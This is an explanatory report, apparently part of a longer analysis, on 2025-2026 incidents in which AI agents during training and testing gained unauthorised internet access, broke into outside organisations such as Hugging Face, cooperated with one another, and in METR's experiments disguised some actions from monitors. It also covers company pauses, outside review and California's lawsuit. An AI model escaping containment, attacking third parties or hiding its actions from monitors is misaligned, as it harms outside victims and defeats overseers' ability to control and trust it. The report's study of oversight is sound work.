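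| Case | Stage | Known harm | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Public use | Break-ins at a few of about thirty targets | Anthropic noticed suspicious use | Closed accounts, warnings to victims |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limited release and spread | Reported unauthorised access | A report that reached Anthropic | An investigation |
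| OpenAI's training runs, May 2026 | Training | Unauthorised internet access | An internal team saw part of it; a later review found more | No effective response at the time |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Testing | Access to three organisations' systems | Anthropic's review of past tests | Suspended hacking tests |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Testing | Stolen code, credentials and limited private data | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Shutdown of the research model, paused training |
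| OpenAI's training run, 20 September 2026 | Training | Limited internet access; no serious damage known | OpenAI's monitoring | An 11-day pause |

The table leaves out most of the harm from public use. Fraud and faked images are too common for anyone to report every case, and a victim may never learn that the attacker used AI. The espionage campaign also had more targets than the attack on Hugging Face. The known cases therefore give no good reason to think that AI does more harm before release than after.

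Some suspected AI incidents turn out to have other causes. In November, after failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, the American homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

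### How common are such incidents?

Companies decide much of what the public learns about AI incidents. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

Other counts are even harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that companies and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Adding these figures together would not give a meaningful total, because one attack may affect several organisations and a "security incident" may be a false alarm.

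Incidents with an outside victim are more likely to become public. Hugging Face had its own reasons to disclose the July attack, but nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed if the agents had reached only OpenAI's own research cluster. The public record may therefore understate problems during training and internal use.

The tests themselves, by contrast, probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because their designers want to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Agents that worked for longer were more likely to join the others. A model that attacks outsiders under such conditions may rarely do so when customers use it.

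Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the first three incidents came from more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. At this rate, a developer that carried out a million such runs a year would expect about 21 incidents. But the rate covers only one company's tests, not training or public use. It also treats runs as separate, whereas the attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as about 700 runs that went wrong.

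### What the pauses stopped

The pauses were small trials of control over development, which the companies imposed on themselves.

| Developer and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5 July | Hacking tests | Agents had taken control of a shared service | About two days |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests and some training | Breaches during its tests | Several weeks for some training |
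| OpenAI, late July to August | Work with the research model; reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; its largest planned run | Hugging Face, and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks for reinforcement learning; until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model in training gained internet access | 11 days |

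The two-day pause in July failed. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, but those leading the response did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating. When the tests resumed, the agents quickly found other flaws. This supports the formal models' finding that a pause helps only if somebody uses it to learn or to make the system safer.

Less is known about Anthropic's pause. According to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, Anthropic temporarily halted training and strengthened its security (OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026)). In its own post of 31 August, Anthropic described a narrower pause, of several weeks, in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

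OpenAI's August pause seems to have achieved more. Before July, the company had not monitored all the training runs and tests in which models used tools. Afterwards it required such monitoring for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 September the company noticed within minutes, if California's complaint is accurate.

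The complaint also alleges that nothing stopped the September run automatically and that it continued for another two hours. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. If this alert counted as severe, staff took about four times as long as the rules allowed. The alert of 27 June had already shown that better monitoring is of limited use if nobody responds in time.

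During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that the company now uses offline environments. The company found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may exist.

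### Who could check

OpenAI and Anthropic decided when to stop, how long to wait and what repairs were enough. Apparently no outside body confirmed that the work had stopped.

The METR and Redwood researchers had unusually good but limited access to the July incident. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They could not question the research model, and OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were outside their remit. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR admits that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. It also says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside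 investigators affected some drafting decisions.

In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said in October that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI has since announced wider access for four outside groups (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce). The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that they will see experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. This is better than relying on a company's blog posts, but it would not let an inspector arrive unannounced and check whether a training run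 has stopped.

California's lawsuit could result in a stronger check. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and wants a court to order changes in how the company conducts tests. OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says that all leading developers face such risks. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model. A court order would matter much more, and it would regulate development under general laws not written for AI.

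The pauses therefore show that a company can stop some frontier work for days or weeks when it is alarmed, at a cost that OpenAI calls significant. They are much weaker evidence that several rivals could keep to a long, binding halt. Neither company had to trust a competitor, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned run after the August pause instead of accepting a lasting limit on the run's size.

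In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision restricted only deployment. By November the release of GPT-6.2 Astra was also uncertain, though OpenAI had not confirmed that any delay was connected with the incidents.

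### Would better security have been enough?

Properly containing and monitoring the agents would have been the most direct remedy for the July attack. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, argues that instructions to a model cannot make up for weaknesses in the infrastructure around it. Forescout has an interest in selling security, but the argument fits the Anthropic cases well. A developer can make sure that a test is disconnected from the internet without training smaller models.

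OpenAI's later experiments also support this view. With the instructions and software it uses in its products, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that had applied equally to all 700 attackers, only about seven would have taken part, and each would have had far fewer partners. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both estimates are OpenAI's own, and it improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

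Some of these safeguards would interfere with the test. For example, a filter that blocks hacking would prevent OpenAI from measuring how well a model can hack. Monitoring, isolation and letting an agent stop when a task is impossible would not interfere.

A cap on training compute would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a cap high enough to allow Sol would presumably also have allowed the research model. Its developers had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. A rule on what post-training may reward, or a duty to monitor post-training, would have addressed the problem more directly. Like data filtering, these would be early controls that do not limit model size.

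Even so, the incidents show the weakness of relying on security alone. OpenAI thought its repairs were good enough on 7 July, but they proved inadequate within a day. It strengthened its defences again in August, but a model still got out in September. OpenAI's own agents then found more flaws. Safeguards may also fail together if a model can interfere with the records its monitors rely on. In small experiments, METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

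A limit on training could help here because it fails for different reasons. If containment improves more slowly than models do, slowing the increase in capability gives security staff time to find the next flaw before a stronger model does. How much this matters depends on whether the damage from a failure can be repaired. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and OpenAI could rebuild its cluster, so both companies could learn from the July attack. A developer that expects the next failure to be irreversible cannot rely on learning from it, and so has a much stronger reason to hold back training until its defences have withstood serious attempts to break them.
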